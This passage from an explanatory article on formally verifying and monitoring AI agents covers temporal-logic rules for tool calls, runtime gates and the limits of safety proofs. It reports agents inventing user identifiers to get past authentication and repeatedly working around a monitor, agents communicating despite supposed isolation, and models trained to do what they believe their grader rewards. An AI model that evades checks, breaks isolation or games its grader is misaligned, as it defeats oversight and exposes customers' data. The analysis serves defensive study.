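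Of the 38 studies, 15 check a plan or workflow before the agent acts, 8 check during the run and 6 afterwards. AgentProof, which works before the run, turns an agent's program into a graph of possible steps and takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 steps. It found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows, and 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentProof requires a workflow that is fixed in advance, but many agents decide what to do next as they go.

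Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions while the agent runs. When a tool call would break a rule, it makes the model generate a permitted call instead. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task performance score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Checks of this kind look only one or a few actions ahead, and Dantas and colleagues put the reach of existing verified systems at 5 to 30 actions.

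Someone also has to translate each rule from ordinary language into a formula. On one benchmark, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning tasks into a formal planning language. Its output was syntactically valid in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models probably do better. But a mistranslated rule can still look correct and pass every formal check, because the solver doesn't check whether the formula matches what the rule's author meant.

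### A rule about tool calls

Dantas and colleagues give the example that authentication must come before access to data. Suppose a customer-service agent can confirm a customer's identity and open that customer's records. Let auth(c) be the event that the identity check for customer c succeeds, and read(c) the event that the agent opens c's records. The rule for every customer c is

□¬read(c) ∨ (¬read(c) U auth(c)).

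In words, the agent does not open the records of c unless the identity check for c has already succeeded.

A small program can enforce this with one yes-or-no variable per customer. The variable starts at "no" and changes to "yes" when auth(c) occurs. While it is "no", the program blocks read(c). A simple induction shows that no run breaks the rule, whatever the language model does. The guarantee holds for runs of any length and models of any size, which is more than most of the proofs about small policies achieve. But it covers little, as the following runs show.

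| Events | Does the rule hold? | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| auth(17), read(17) | yes | nothing, if customer 17 is the one asking |
| read(17), auth(17) | no | |
| auth(17), read(42) | no | |
| auth(42), read(42), but customer 17 is asking | yes | the agent used someone else's identifier |
| auth(17), read(17), then an email with the records to a stranger | yes | what happens to the data afterwards |
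| a copy of the whole database through another tool | yes | any route other than read |
| no events | yes | whether the agent helps anyone |

A cruder rule that only requires some identity check before any access would also accept the third run. Applying the rule separately to each customer would reject that run but still accept the runs below it.

An agent could realistically use a wrong identifier. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication after the legitimate route was closed. They suggest checking every identifier against a reliable record, which none of the systems they reviewed does. This check would catch an invented identifier unless it happened to belong to a real customer. To catch that case, the program must also verify who is making the request. The rule would then need a new variable for the requester's identity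 and a trustworthy way to set it.

Closing the other gaps requires adding more events to the formula. This is manageable for an agent with ten narrow tools, but much harder for one that can run any command on a computer, because thousands of commands could copy the same file.

### Verified parts in an unverified system

The cart shows when a small verified part can protect a large system. Suppose a language model now chooses the cart's speed, and nobody knows how it decides. A gate sits between the model and the motor. At distance d, the gate allows speed v only if

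d − v − 0.2 > 1,

so that even the strongest push towards the wall leaves the cart more than 1 m away. Otherwise the gate applies a brake that holds the cart still. If the cart is more than 1 m away now, it will be more than 1 m away after the next step in either case. By induction it never reaches the limit. The language model does not appear in this proof, so its size and training make no difference.

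The proof holds only if the sensor reports the right distance, the brake holds, and every command passes through the gate. Without a brake, blocking a command would only set the commanded speed to zero, and the cart could still drift from 1.1 m to 0.9 m. Blocking an action makes a system safe only if the system is safe when it does nothing. When an agent tries to delete a file, blocking it is usually harmless, but stopping an agent that has already moved half of a company's records to a new database may not be.

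The safeguard that stopped the crashes in the highway study met similar conditions. Every action passed through it, and the car could brake.

Results for AI agents are less encouraging. In a study by Dantas and colleagues of two language models on customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions. But in most settings, the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. They kept trying other ways around the monitor, often with invented identifiers.

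The 95% figure counts a task that ends with nothing done as a failure, so many of these tasks may not have ended in harm. The models were small, with about 9 and 20 billion parameters, so some of the failures may have had little to do with the monitor. The review rates the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study in one narrow setting. The result still shows why a high blocking rate can mislead. If each forbidden attempt has a 6% chance of getting through and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 46%. The highway safeguard and the gate on the cart let no forbidden attempts through as long as their models are right. Agent-C's results also suggest that offering a permitted alternative works better than blocking alone.

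Combining several agents adds assumptions about how they interact. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated a security incident and found that agents in an evaluation had communicated although they were supposed to be isolated. In the small proofs, this would be a failed environment assumption. When a proof assumes isolation, its transition relation lets each agent's next observation depend on its own actions and the outside world, but not on what the other agents do. A message between agents is a transition that the model excludes, so any proof that relied on isolation stops applying, even if the proof about each separate agent has no errors.

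Claims about independent safeguards often depend on the same assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two monitors that each miss 1 violation in 100 would then both miss only 1 in 10,000. If the monitors are copies of one language model, or can exchange messages, they may miss the same violations. The joint rate could then be as high as 1 in 100, and verifying each monitor separately would not reveal this.

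### When a model has learned to please its grader

The evidence about the language model itself usually comes from tests that cover a list of situations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do what their developers want or what they believe is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

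The researchers trained copies of the same model on documents that gave them opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compared their behavior. In a training run of an OpenAI model without safety training, later versions tended to do what they believed the grader rewards more than earlier versions did. Training can thus produce a model that passes a list of checks because it expects a grader to reward the right answers. Such a model may behave differently when it expects something else.

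A proof over a whole range of inputs would be stronger evidence than a list of tests. If the range included situations with and without a grader, the proof would cover the model's behaviour in both, whatever the reason for that behaviour. Nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large language model, partly because no known range of numbers corresponds to "the model believes that nobody is grading it".

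The gate on the cart avoids the problem because its proof holds for any sequence of proposed speeds. A gate with an incomplete rule is more vulnerable. An agent trained only to help customers might use a wrong identifier by accident, but if developers reward an agent for getting past the identity check, training will favour any method that works, including those the rule misses.
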